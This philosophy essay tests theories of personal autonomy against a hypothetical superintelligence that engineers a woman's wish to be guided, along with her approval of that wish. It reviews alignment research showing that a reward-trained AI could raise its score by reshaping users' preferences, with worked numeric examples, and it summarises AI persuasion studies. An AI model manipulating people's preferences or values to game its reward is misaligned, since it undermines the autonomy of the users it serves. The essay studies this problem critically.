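# Theories of Autonomy and Preferences Engineered by a Superintelligence

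## What a theory of autonomy must decide

Personal autonomy is the self-government of an individual. An autonomous person lives by motives that are in some sense her own, not imposed on her by other people. The word comes from the ancient Greek *auto-nomos*, which described self-governing city-states. It became a common description of persons only during the European Enlightenment, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*. Immanuel Kant gave autonomy a central place in moral philosophy, and John Stuart Mill defended something very like it in *On Liberty* without using the word. The present debate began in the 1970s with the work of the American philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin.

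Doctors ask for a patient's consent, and liberal states mostly refrain from overruling adults for their own good, on the assumption that an adult's decisions about her life are hers to make. That assumption is hard to defend unless the preferences behind the decisions are also hers. Philosophers have often taken a person's approval of a preference, after reflection, as the sign that it is her own. A superintelligence, a digital mind far more capable than any human, might be able to produce both the preference and the approval, which would make the approval much weaker evidence that the preference is hers.

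In a hypothetical case, Ana ran her own affairs for years but now wants a digital mind to make her major decisions, such as where she lives and what work she does. If a friend asks whether she is content to want this, she thinks it over and says yes. Whether her wish is autonomous depends on what autonomy requires and, on most theories, also on facts about Ana that her answer does not reveal.

### Freedom of action and Kant's moral autonomy

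Ana is free to act as she likes. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, quotes Frankfurt's rough definition of freedom of action, "the freedom to do what one wants to do", and Ana has it, since nobody prevents her from handing her decisions over. Autonomy concerns an earlier point, namely where the want came from and whether it belongs to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) draws the line in the same place: freedom is about the ability to act without constraint, and autonomy is about the independence and authenticity of the desires that move a person to act in the first place. On this view a prisoner can have desires that are entirely his own and no chance to act on them. (Some philosophers, Marina Oshana among them, also make power over one's own life a condition of autonomy, which narrows the gap.)

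Kant meant something more specific. He held that the will is autonomous when it gives itself the moral law, a law that any rational being could accept, and he treated feelings and inclinations as external to that process. Personal autonomy is not tied to morality in this way. Most philosophers who write about it allow that a villain can be autonomous, and they apply the term to choices of career or diet as readily as to questions of duty. Kant's notion is also of little help with Ana, because it treats all inclinations as external to the will, and the dispute is about the difference between an inclination that a machine gave her and one that she developed herself. His essay on enlightenment is closer to her situation, since Ana now wishes to stop doing more or less what he urged there, which was to use one's own understanding "without direction from another".

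### Competence and authenticity

Most theories set two kinds of condition. Competence conditions require that the person can reason, control herself and carry out what she decides, without illness or systematic self-deception getting in the way. Authenticity conditions require that her motive be her own.

Competence is unlikely to settle a case like Ana's. A crude brainwasher might leave his victim noticeably confused or unable to follow an argument, but a sufficiently able digital mind could preserve or even improve Ana's memory, logic and self-control. A theory must therefore rely mostly on authenticity, which is harder to define than competence.

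The most influential definition starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker's desire for a cigarette is a first-order desire, a desire to do or have something. She may also have a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have, such as the wish that she did not want cigarettes. Frankfurt and Dworkin both built on this difference. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she endorses it, meaning that she approves of it on reflection. The reluctant smoker does not endorse her craving, so when she acts on it she is not governing herself with respect to smoking. Endorsing a desire takes more than admitting to it, since the smoker can freely admit to the craving and still want to be rid of it. Some critics think that requiring approval is too demanding, because people have plenty of traits that are authentically theirs but that they do not much like.

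Ana's desires are in better order than the smoker's. She wants the mind to decide for her, and she is glad to want it.

The smoker also shows why it matters what is being called autonomous. Local autonomy, which Frankfurt's test assesses, concerns a single preference or choice. Global autonomy, which Oshana's test assesses, concerns a person's command over her life as a whole. The smoker lacks local autonomy where smoking is concerned, but she may have plenty of global autonomy. Oshana (2002), in *The misguided marriage of responsibility and autonomy*, argues that philosophers often confuse the two. The confusion would matter in Ana's case, which could be the reverse of the smoker's. Ana's choice to hand over her decisions might be locally autonomous and still leave her with little command over the life that follows.

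A theory must also decide how much autonomy requires. As an ideal, autonomy may mean freedom from every distorting influence, which perhaps nobody has ever achieved. The basic autonomy that protects a person from interference requires less, and it is the kind at stake when somebody asks whether to respect Ana's wish.

### Procedural, historical and substantive theories

Procedural theories, such as Frankfurt's and Dworkin's, judge a preference by how the person reflects on it or came to hold it, whatever the preference is for. On such a theory, Ana could autonomously want almost anything, including a life under someone else's direction, if she reflects on that preference or came to hold it in the right way.

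In historical theories, whether a preference is autonomous depends partly on how the person acquired it. John Christman and Alfred Mele have developed the best-known of these theories. Historical theories are usually also procedural, because they place conditions on how a preference was formed and not on its content. If two people hold the same desire with the same conviction but acquired it differently, a historical theorist might count only one of them as autonomous.

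Substantive theories add requirements about values, contents or social conditions. Strong versions exclude some preferences outright, such as a preference for slavery, and Susan Wolf's requires that the person be able to tell right from wrong. Weaker versions require only an attitude such as self-respect. Relational theories cut across this division, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains. In some, other people only help or hinder the development of a person's autonomy, as good and bad parents do. In others, including Oshana's, a person's relations with others are part of her autonomy itself.

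A substantive theorist may be suspicious of Ana's wish whatever its history, because she wants somebody else to decide. But many people defer to others in ways that few would call a failure of self-government. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook is a standard work in medical ethics, accept that a patient can autonomously choose to follow the norms of a religion or a community. If a theory rules out deference as such, only people who live in ways the theorist approves of count as autonomous. Defenders of substantive theories reply that a purely procedural notion misses what makes autonomy worth having.

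Philosophers do not always use these labels in the same way. Joel Anderson's *Disputing Autonomy* keeps "procedural" for Dworkin, Christman and Mele and calls Frankfurt's view "structural", because Frankfurt looks only at how a person's desires fit together now. Freyenhagen's *Autonomy's Substance* goes further and finds the common division between content-neutral and substantive accounts full of confusion. It is safer to ask which facts about Ana would change each theory's verdict: her present attitudes, her past, what she wants, or who holds power over her.

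### Ordinary adults and brainwashed ones

In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) first set out conditions that any adequate account of autonomy must meet, then offered his own account. Two of these conditions matter most for engineered preferences.

A theory must count most ordinary adults as autonomous, largely because autonomy is connected with legal responsibility, equal political standing and protection from paternalism, which nearly all adults are supposed to have. But no adult chose her own upbringing. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, grants that no person is self-made, in the sense of a fully formed will "blossoming out of nowhere". Wolf, quoted in Cushing's *Self made* (2017), calls literal self-creation "not just empirically, but logically, impossible". A person would need some values to choose her values, and those would have to come from somewhere. Even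 partial self-making seems uncommon. Arpaly, in *Responsibility, Applied Ethics, and Complex Autonomy Theories*, observes that people who deliberately and successfully reshape their characters are rarer than people who keep their New Year's resolutions.

A theory must also explain why brainwashing undermines autonomy, not just list it as a forbidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) reports wide agreement that brainwashing and addiction are the standard threats to autonomy, but no agreement about exactly what makes them threats.

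These demands are in tension. The most natural explanation of why a brainwashed man lacks autonomy is that his desire came from outside him, through causes he did not control. But the same is true of everybody who learned a language or a religion from their parents. Incompatibilists accept this consequence. They hold that nobody governs herself if prior causes beyond her control determine her motives, so for them mind control only makes a general predicament easier to see. If our motives do have such causes, this view explains the harm of brainwashing but implies that ordinary people are not autonomous either.

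Another option is to ignore the past and judge autonomy only by whether a person's desires fit her current attitudes toward them. Many ordinary adults then count as autonomous, regardless of their upbringing. But so does a brainwashed person, if the brainwasher instilled both the desire and her endorsement of it. Asking whether she endorses that endorsement raises the same problem one level up, and so on without end.

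The remaining option is to find a feature that distinguishes the bad influences from the harmless ones. Perhaps brainwashing is bad because it destroys the victim's ability to question her attitudes, or because it makes her reasoning insensitive to the reasons there are, or because it takes away the self-respect she needs to form her own views. All of these seem plausible for human brainwashing as people usually imagine it.

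An engineered endorsement makes the search much harder. Suppose that the digital mind rewrites Ana's desire, her endorsement and her standards of reflection while she sleeps. Almost everyone will feel that this overnight edit undermines her autonomy at least as badly as brainwashing does. Yet it need not leave any of the marks just listed. Ana may wake up able to question her attitudes, with her self-respect intact and her reasoning in good order. The *Personal Autonomy* entry already allows that someone could manipulate a brain so that each resulting endorsement is highly responsive to reasons. The problem with the overnight edit would then have to lie in how Ana got the attitudes. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is very difficult to say which ways of forming an attitude confer autonomy and which undermine it without relying on the very notion of autonomy to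 be explained.

Suppose instead that the mind arranges Ana's education and surroundings from birth so that she will grow up to want its guidance. This case makes it harder to defend the claim that ordinary adults are autonomous, because the mind uses the same means as any upbringing. Parents choose schools and stories, and many of them hope for a particular result. A theorist who condemns the designed upbringing because somebody intended the outcome must also condemn many families. One clear difference is that parents are bad at producing the result they want. Arpaly remarks that any parent who tries to shape a child's character knows how hard it is to predict what will work, whereas a superintelligence might predict it very well. If a theory relies on this difference, it must explain why the accuracy of someone else's forecast should decide whether a preference is Ana's own, which is not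 obvious.

### Evidence from the debate on moral responsibility

Many of the cases philosophers use to think about manipulation come from the debate about moral responsibility rather than the one about autonomy. To be morally responsible for something is, roughly, to be a fit target for praise, blame and similar responses because of it. Writers on responsibility wanted to know whether people can deserve such responses if earlier causes fix everything they do, and they invented manipulated agents to test their answers. Frankfurt's theory also began in this debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out that he was analysing freedom of the will, and that writers on autonomy adopted his account as a model of autonomy.

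John Martin Fischer, writing in O'Connor and Sandis's *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action* (2010), describes "parallel literatures" on responsibility and autonomy, with similar analyses and objections but oddly little contact between them. He also sees "mission creep" in Frankfurt's work, because the early articles ask what makes a person responsible and the later ones move towards the idea of a true self. Scanlon reread twenty-five years of Frankfurt's articles and noticed a similar shift, from the preconditions of moral appraisal to an ideal of psychic health. A reader who borrows from Frankfurt therefore needs to check which of these questions he was answering.

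A person can be responsible for an act that was not fully autonomous. Arpaly discusses an example of David Velleman's in which a man meets an old friend to settle a minor difference, finds himself shouting, and ends the friendship. Only later does he realise that old grievances had hardened into a resolution to break with the friend. Velleman argues that the outburst came from the man's resentment rather than from the man himself, so it was not fully autonomous. Most people would still blame him for it, and Velleman replies that he is to blame for failing to keep watch over his resentment. Arpaly doubts that this reply works in general. If the friend had been turning into a scoundrel, the outburst might deserve some praise, and the man's failure to keep watch cannot explain why.

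Philosophers disagree about how autonomy and moral responsibility are related. Fischer thinks that autonomy requires responsibility but also requires being guided from within. He leaves open whether someone meets that further condition if she sincerely believes she ought to take her cues from another person, which is very nearly Ana's position. Oshana holds that autonomous agency and responsible agency are logically distinct. Michael McKenna, in *The relationship between autonomous and morally responsible agency*, argues that on one reasonable account of autonomy neither is necessary for the other, partly because a person needs to know less to be autonomous than to be morally responsible.

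This limits what one can infer about autonomy from a case borrowed from the debate over responsibility. If a manipulated agent is responsible for what she did, it does not follow on any of these three views that she was autonomous. If she is not responsible, it follows on Fischer's view that she was not autonomous, but not on McKenna's. It also matters why she is not responsible. Somebody who acts in reasonable ignorance of the facts may deserve no blame and still be governing herself, so such a case has little bearing on Ana. A case in which the agent is not responsible because the motive was never hers bears on Ana directly. Even then the question needs rephrasing, since nobody proposes to blame Ana for wanting help with her decisions. If the original author asked whether a manipulated killer deserves punishment, the question about autonomy is whether the desire to kill was his own.

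## How a digital mind could shape a preference and its endorsement

Ana's answer to her friend doesn't explain how she came to want the mind's guidance, and saying "the mind influenced her" would be too vague. A judge would need to establish whether the mind used its power at all and, if so, what it changed, through what channel, when, how openly and for whose benefit.

### The facts to establish

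The mind might change only Ana's first-order desire. She would then want to let it choose her flat and her job while still thinking poorly of people who live that way. Like the reluctant smoker, she would have a desire she disapproves of, and she might well suspect interference. If the mind also changed her endorsement, that discomfort would disappear. It could also change her standards of reflection, which she uses to decide whether to approve of a desire. These include what she counts as a good reason, how much independence matters to her, and how hard she looks for objections. She could then examine her wish as carefully as she liked and approve of it every time.

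The channel of influence matters because an argument reaches Ana through her own judgment, and she can reject it. Rearranging her surroundings (the people she meets, the options a screen lists first) works partly around her judgment, and rewriting her brain bypasses it entirely. Mele's test is whether an influence bypassed the person's judgment, and Dworkin's is whether it subverted her reflection, so applying either requires knowing which channel was used.

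The timing of a change matters because an adult, unlike a newborn, already has values with which to resist or welcome a new desire. Speed also matters, because Ana would have many chances to object to a change that takes ten years but none if it happened overnight.

Openness comes in degrees. Ana might know that she is talking to a machine but not that it has an aim, or know its aim but not its method. She might also learn everything afterwards, when she doesn't mind because her standards have been altered.

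The mind may act for Ana's sake, for a company that sells its services, or to raise a score that its designers gave it as a goal. Its motive is separate from how open it is with her, since it could help her in secret or tell her frankly that someone else will profit.

The mind's ability to rewrite Ana's preferences is not evidence that it did so. To say that it influenced her, we have to compare what she wants with a baseline of what she would otherwise have wanted. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses the way a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. That baseline works well enough for an adult whose preferences the mind edits one night, but it is much less clear what Ana would have wanted if the mind had not raised her.

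### Ana's case in five versions

Ana's wish and her endorsement of it are the same in all five versions, and only the history differs.

| Version | What the mind shapes | Channel | When | What Ana knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight edit | Desire, endorsement and standards of reflection | Direct rewriting while she sleeps | One night in adulthood | Nothing |
| Selected arguments | Desire and, through her own thinking, endorsement | True statements and sound arguments | Years of adulthood | The arguments, but not why the mind picked them |
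| Designed upbringing | Desire, endorsement and standards as they first form | Education and surroundings | From birth | Nothing about the plan |
| Agreed change | The same as in the overnight edit | Direct rewriting | Adulthood, after she consents | The method and the result, in advance |
| Unused power | Nothing | None | Never | That the mind could have changed her |

The overnight edit and the agreed change can use the same technique, so a theory that judges them differently must treat openness and consent as relevant. If the mind obtained Ana's consent by choosing whichever explanation would win her over, the consent is not her own, and the agreed change becomes a case of selected arguments that ends with her formal agreement. Selected arguments differ from the overnight edit mainly in how the mind influences Ana, since it tells her only true things and she judges them herself. In the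 designed upbringing, the mind does not replace any values Ana already held. She runs her own affairs as a young woman, and she develops the desire about when the mind expected.

None of the versions specifies who benefits. We can test whether a theory's verdict depends on this by considering each version first with a mind that acts for Ana's good, then with one that acts for its owner.

People could easily come to want what Ana wants without any engineering, even though unused power may look like an artificial addition. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines a benevolent AI so much more capable than people that they usually get worse results by deciding for themselves. They hand over one decision after another and gradually lose the skill of deciding. Ana could arrive at her wish this way without the mind altering her desires. Krook still counts the outcome as a loss of autonomy,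 which is a judgment about the life she ends up with rather than the origin of her wish.

Ana's wish for guidance is an awkward test case, because if a theory rejects it after the overnight edit, the reason could be the edit or the deference itself. To separate the two, suppose that Ana instead wants to leave the city and farm, deciding for herself what to plant and when to sell. The mind could produce this wish by any of the same methods, or leave her to form it. If a theory rejects both wishes after an overnight edit, the reason is their origin, but if it rejects only the wish for guidance, the reason is that wish's content.

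### Why a mind might gain by changing what people want

A malicious owner could order a digital mind to change Ana's preferences, but a more ordinary cause would be the way it was trained. Designers train many AI systems with a reward, a number that goes up when the system does well, and training strengthens whatever behaviour raises it. If the number measures how well the system satisfies people's preferences, the system can raise it either by changing the world to suit those preferences or by changing the preferences to suit what it can easily deliver.

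The scores in this example are invented and range from 0 to 1. Ana at first wants to make her own decisions with the mind as her adviser. She asks for more options, dislikes most of them and changes her plans, and the best outcome the mind can achieve scores 0.6 by this preference. If the mind first makes her want it to decide for her, and then does so, the outcome scores 0.95 by her new preference but 0.2 by her old one. A designer who measures Ana's satisfaction at the end will record an improvement of 0.35, although she is 0.4 worse off by her original preference.

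A wish for guidance is especially convenient for a digital mind to create, because almost anything the mind then decides will satisfy it. A wish to farm is less convenient, unless people who farm make fewer demands of the mind.

If the change takes time, the mind has a reason to make it only when it plans far enough ahead. Suppose the first period scores 0.2, because Ana still holds her old preference while the mind works on her, and every later period scores 0.95. Over two periods the total is 1.15, which is less than the 1.2 the mind would get by serving her as she is. Over three periods the total is 2.1, compared with 1.8 for serving her as she is. The mind could make this calculation without disliking Ana or having any view about autonomy.

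Stuart Russell argued in 2019 that systems built to satisfy future preferences would try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, formalized the argument. The standard model of a learning system, a Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for moving between states and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function also depend on a variable θ, which represents the person's cognitive state, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can now alter θ as well as the world, and people with different values of θ may score the same step differently. The designer therefore has to decide whose θ to use for scoring.

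In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob initially scores the first exposure at minus 100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each later one at plus 100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, exposing him produces a net gain from the third step onwards. The paper also proves more generally that, in simple settings where a change of preference is permanent, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change if the best long-run average score after it is higher than the best without it. Ana's case meets this condition, since her best average is 0.95 after the change and 0.6 without it.

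They argue that this resembles what designers already do. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks add up users' reactions, each of which reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Chatbots learn partly from people who compare answers after reading them, which is closer to scoring everything by the final preference. This gives a system even more to gain from influencing people, because their earlier views don't count at all. These claims are about what a training method rewards, and a particular system may never learn to influence preferences.

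Scoring everything by Ana's original preference would solve the problem in the example above, since 0.6 is greater than 0.2, but it would also hold people to whatever they wanted on the day of measurement. If the system had first measured Bob's preferences when he was a believer, it would keep him one, and would pull him back if he began to doubt. This way of scoring would not necessarily prevent influence, either. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet, but becoming one would make him hate being a poet. A system that scored outcomes by his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

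Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either rewards influence that people may not want or forbids too much. Their most cautious proposal allows a policy only if every version of the person that could come about would score it at least as highly as doing nothing. If doing nothing scored 0.5 by Ana's old preference, the rule would forbid changing her, because changing her scores only 0.2 by that preference. Often, though, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

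They also point out that most people's reaction reverses if the story changes but the mathematics stays the same. Suppose that the person is a heavy drinker, that serving his present preference scores 0.6, and that treatment leads to a life he would have scored at 0.2 beforehand but scores at 0.95 when sober. These numbers are identical to Ana's, yet many people would call the change a recovery. A designer who wants to tell which change respects the person cannot do so from the scores alone and needs something like a theory of autonomy.

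Later work has mostly stopped looking for the right moment to measure preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant. It proposes that an assistant should meet standards that suit its role and that the people concerned have agreed on. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested training people and rewording questions so that the answers would fit the model of choice that a learning algorithm assumes. The training helped the algorithm recover what people valued. The aim was to change how people express a preference, not the preference itself, but a judge who has only Ana's answers may struggle to tell which has changed.

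Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will shape preferences and propose limits on how they do it. One limit is reflective endorsement, which requires that a person looking back from her final preferences not regret the path that led to them. The overnight edit would meet this requirement, because Ana would look back with preferences the mind wrote. Their framework also limits how far a system may shift somebody's preferences or beliefs, and that limit would have to rule out the edit. They grant that the endorsement test depends on when it is applied and mention testing over a longer window instead, but that would not help if the edit is permanent.

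### How far conversation moves people

No existing system can rewrite a person overnight, but the selected arguments have a partial counterpart in experiments that measure how a conversation with an AI changes people's views. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. Agreement ended up about 8 points higher than in a control group when the model was simply told to be persuasive, and about 10.6 points higher when it was told to supply facts and evidence. A month after one of the experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

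One of their methods looks like a crude version of what the mind does to Ana. A second model predicted how much each candidate reply would change the person's mind, and the system sent the best of at least twelve at every turn. This added 2.3 points for open models and well under 1 point for the leading commercial ones. Giving the models personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. That counts against the popular fear that persuasion works by finding each person's weak spot, at least at these systems' level of skill. The mind that selects arguments for Ana is also assumed to tell her only true things, whereas the methods that made these models more persuasive made them less accurate.

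In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with analysis plans fixed in advance, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than competitive debaters did, even though the debaters chose the issues and competed for cash prizes. All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much text it can produce, because when it was held to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims they read had almost no relation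 to whether they thought the other side had made things up.

Among 2,782 people who rated the issues again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. But a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and Ana talks to the mind for years. Nobody has tested conversations over that long a period, and it is hard to guess whether repeated small effects would add up, level off or provoke resistance.

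People can change their ratings without changing their behaviour, so two groups of researchers looked at behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour in experiments that used petitions. In the 2026 work by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they found no detectable effect of either conversation.

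Warning people about AI persuasion seems to help somewhat. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a general warning before talking to a persuasive model, and in one study some also read about that model's motives. The intervention gave some protection. In earlier research, however, biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after an explicit warning. Ana might resist the mind's arguments better if she knew why it chose them, but the evidence does not suggest that she would be immune.

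### Beliefs, preferences and endorsements

How a person rates a policy depends on both what she believes and what she cares about. If Ana comes to believe that the digital mind would choose a better job for her than she would, she may want it to choose even though she cares about the same things as before. If that belief is false, correcting it should remove the wish. But if the mind makes her care less about choosing for herself, learning new facts may not change her wish back. Making her approve of caring less would be a further change, and changing what she accepts as grounds for approval would be another.

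Most of the persuasion experiments measured the combined effect of giving people information and changing what they value. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. In an early experiment, the researchers assigned the target's preferences, so a persuader could succeed only by revealing the right information. In one condition, human persuaders planned this better than OpenAI's o3 model. When the targets were real people with their own preferences, persuaders could also succeed by changing what the targets valued, and o3 outperformed the humans. The results show that a system can be persuasive without much skill at planning around fixed preferences, but not how much of o3's success came from changing values.

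Two other experiments measured something closer to values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. On a nine-point scale, a chatbot that argued for strictness moved the average from 3.2 to 4.4, and one that argued for leniency moved it from 7.5 to 7.0. Both shifts lasted two weeks among the 47 who returned, while ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change. The title somewhat overstates the results, because participants judged particular acts and their views on punishment showed little consistent change. The chatbot also always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, although the researchers report checks that rule this out.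 Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers infer from this that they did not notice the influence, but this is indirect evidence at best.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured the general values of 200 adults with a standard questionnaire. The participants gave advice on a personal dilemma, some after chatting with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and others after reading a fixed AI response. Chatting with a model temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. The researchers had introduced the models as thinking partners, not advocates, so people's values can shift without anyone intending it. A digital mind that wanted to change Ana would need the shift to last.

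Evidence from ordinary use is larger in scale but less direct. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations in which users handed moral judgments to the assistant, so that its values might displace their own. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The assistant typically judged the user's partner or relatives in these cases, and users asked for more judgments and seldom argued. Some users in the wider sample sounded much like Ana, telling the assistant that it knew better than they did. The researchers do not treat deference as harmful in itself, and they mostly measured the potential for harm.

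In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential of this kind received more approval than average. Training on such ratings could therefore give a system an incentive to change preferences, and it might learn to produce more of these conversations. However, when Sharma and colleagues tested one model of the kind that supplies rewards in training, it did little to encourage or discourage the behaviour.

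These experiments recorded how people rated policies, acts and values, and whether they gave money, but none set out to measure endorsement, meaning whether people were glad to have the attitudes they ended up with. The nearest thing to evidence comes from users who sent messages Claude had drafted for them and later disowned them, one saying "it wasn't me". Those users could still judge what they had done by their own standards. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of the assistant distorting a user's values in their main sample, but their method could detect one only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. It would miss anyone whose endorsement had changed along with their values, because they would see no harm to report.

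## Frankfurt's test of whether the person endorses the desire

Ana's friend came close to applying Harry Frankfurt's test by asking her whether she was content to want the mind's guidance. On Frankfurt's theory, a desire is a person's own if she wants it to be the desire that moves her to act, regardless of where it came from or what it is for. Someone applying the test needs to know a good deal about Ana's present state of mind but very little about her past.

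### The will and second-order volitions

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) tried to explain what distinguishes persons from other creatures. Animals also have first-order desires, and some even seem to deliberate. Nobody acts on every desire she has, and Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that moves a person to act, or would move her if she acted. Ana may still feel some desire to choose her own flat, but if she signs the lease the mind recommends because she wants its guidance, her desire for guidance is her will.

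Some second-order desires have nothing to do with the will. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug to understand them better. The doctor wants to have the craving but not to act on it, and might sensibly put the drug out of reach first. A second-order volition, by contrast, is a desire to be moved to act by a particular first-order desire. Frankfurt thinks that only creatures with second-order volitions are persons, and he calls the rest wantons. A wanton may be very good at getting what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires it acts on. Animals and small children are wantons, and adults sometimes act wantonly.

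Frankfurt illustrates the theory with three drug addicts who cannot resist their cravings. The unwilling addict hates his craving, fights it and loses. He wants to act on his desire to abstain, so he can fairly say that a force other than his own made him take the drug. The wanton addict may also feel torn, but he has no preference about which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade.

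Of the three, the willing addict is most like Ana after the overnight edit. Frankfurt denies that this man's will is free, since the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. But he holds that the man takes the drug freely and "of his own free will", since the craving moves him partly because he is addicted and partly because he wants it to. The man has made the craving his own by endorsing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly concludes that, on a strict version of this kind of theory, an addict who doesn't object to her addiction governs herself.

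The endorsement doesn't have to be wise either. Frankfurt says in a footnote that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought, and that these volitions need not express her moral views. Ana's wish would still be hers even if she endorsed it on a whim.

Frankfurt's subject was free will, but he later used the word "autonomy" himself, contrasting impulsive behaviour with "the autonomy of being under his own control". Writers on autonomy who borrow his theory therefore hardly misrepresent him.

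Ana's wish is unusual because it is a wish to follow someone else. Frankfurt briefly considers a man who admires another so much that he wants to be moved by whatever desire moves his hero, without knowing what that desire is. He sets the case aside as non-standard, because the man may not yet have the desire he wants to act on. But Ana already wants to follow the mind's recommendations, and she acts on that desire whenever she follows one. Over the years she may stop caring which of her other desires move her, and in those matters she would resemble a wanton. Even then, she would have stopped caring because of a desire she endorses, and Frankfurt's theory contains no objection to that.

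### What makes the second-order desire her own

If a first-order desire becomes Ana's own because she has a second-order desire about it, something must make the second-order desire her own too. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why someone could not be a wanton about her second-order desires, having them without caring whether they win. He argued that a second-order desire is still only a desire, so adding one to a conflict adds another competing desire without making any of them more her own than the others. A third-order desire could support the second-order one, but it would need support itself.

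Other critics doubted that the higher desire deserves its authority. Irving Thalberg, in *Hierarchical Analyses of Unfree Action* (1978), questioned why a person's second-order attitudes should represent what she really wants better than her ordinary desires do. Marilyn Friedman, in *Autonomy and the Split-Level Self* (1986), pointed out that people absorb their principles from their upbringing, just as they absorb other attitudes. A woman raised to think she should be a contented housewife may endorse that life and be miserable in it, and her misery may be a better guide to who she is than her principles are. Similarly, if the mind wrote Ana's wish and her endorsement of it but overlooked her irritation at being told where to live, that irritation might be the only part of her attitude the mind had not written.

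Watson proposed replacing the hierarchy with a distinction between desiring something and valuing it. A person's values are the ends and principles she would defend, in a cool and honest moment, as making for a good life. He thought that people deciding what to do mostly ask which action is worth taking, and seldom ask which of their desires they would like to act on. Values also bring the questioning to a natural end, because Ana can reject some of her values from the standpoint of others, but would have no standpoint left if she rejected them all at once. This answers the regress better than Frankfurt's first reply, but it does not protect against the overnight edit. The superintelligence could change what Ana thinks is worth doing as easily as what she wants to want, and she would then judge her new life by her new values.

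People often treat the regress and the problem of manipulation as the same problem. Solving the regress would show that Ana can stop questioning herself at some point without being arbitrary. But the superintelligence could still have chosen where she stops and what she finds there.

### Commitment, wholeheartedness and satisfaction

Frankfurt foresaw the regress in 1971. He wrote that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no question about them remains. Watson thought this amounted to refusing to let the questions continue. In a later essay, *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, Frankfurt admitted that the idea had been obscure but denied that stopping is arbitrary. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) describes his analogy with checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures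 could keep checking the result forever, but she may reasonably stop when her results agree and she expects no conflict from another check. A person can likewise decide in favour of a desire without reservation, confident that more reflection would not change her mind.

But suppose somebody has tampered with her calculator so that every check gives the same wrong total. The agreement between the checks is then no evidence that the total is right. Ana's reflection after the overnight edit seems much like that calculator. Frankfurt could reply that this comparison works only if there is a correct answer, independent of her reflection, about what she really wants. He held that a person makes a desire fully her own by deciding for it, so Ana's decision cannot be a mistake about something already settled. But this reply also weakens the analogy, because checking a sum makes sense only if there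 is a right total to find. David Velleman raised a different objection to Frankfurt's view, using his example of the man who shouted at an old friend to argue that even a decision can be foreign to the person who makes it.

Wholeheartedness is also central to Frankfurt's account. A wholehearted person may have conflicting desires, but she is not divided about which of them she wants to act on. An addict who firmly opposes his craving is wholehearted even while he feels it. The mind could make Ana wholehearted by strengthening the side it favours or deleting everything on the other side. Deletion would probably be more reliable, since a desire she merely disowns might come back.

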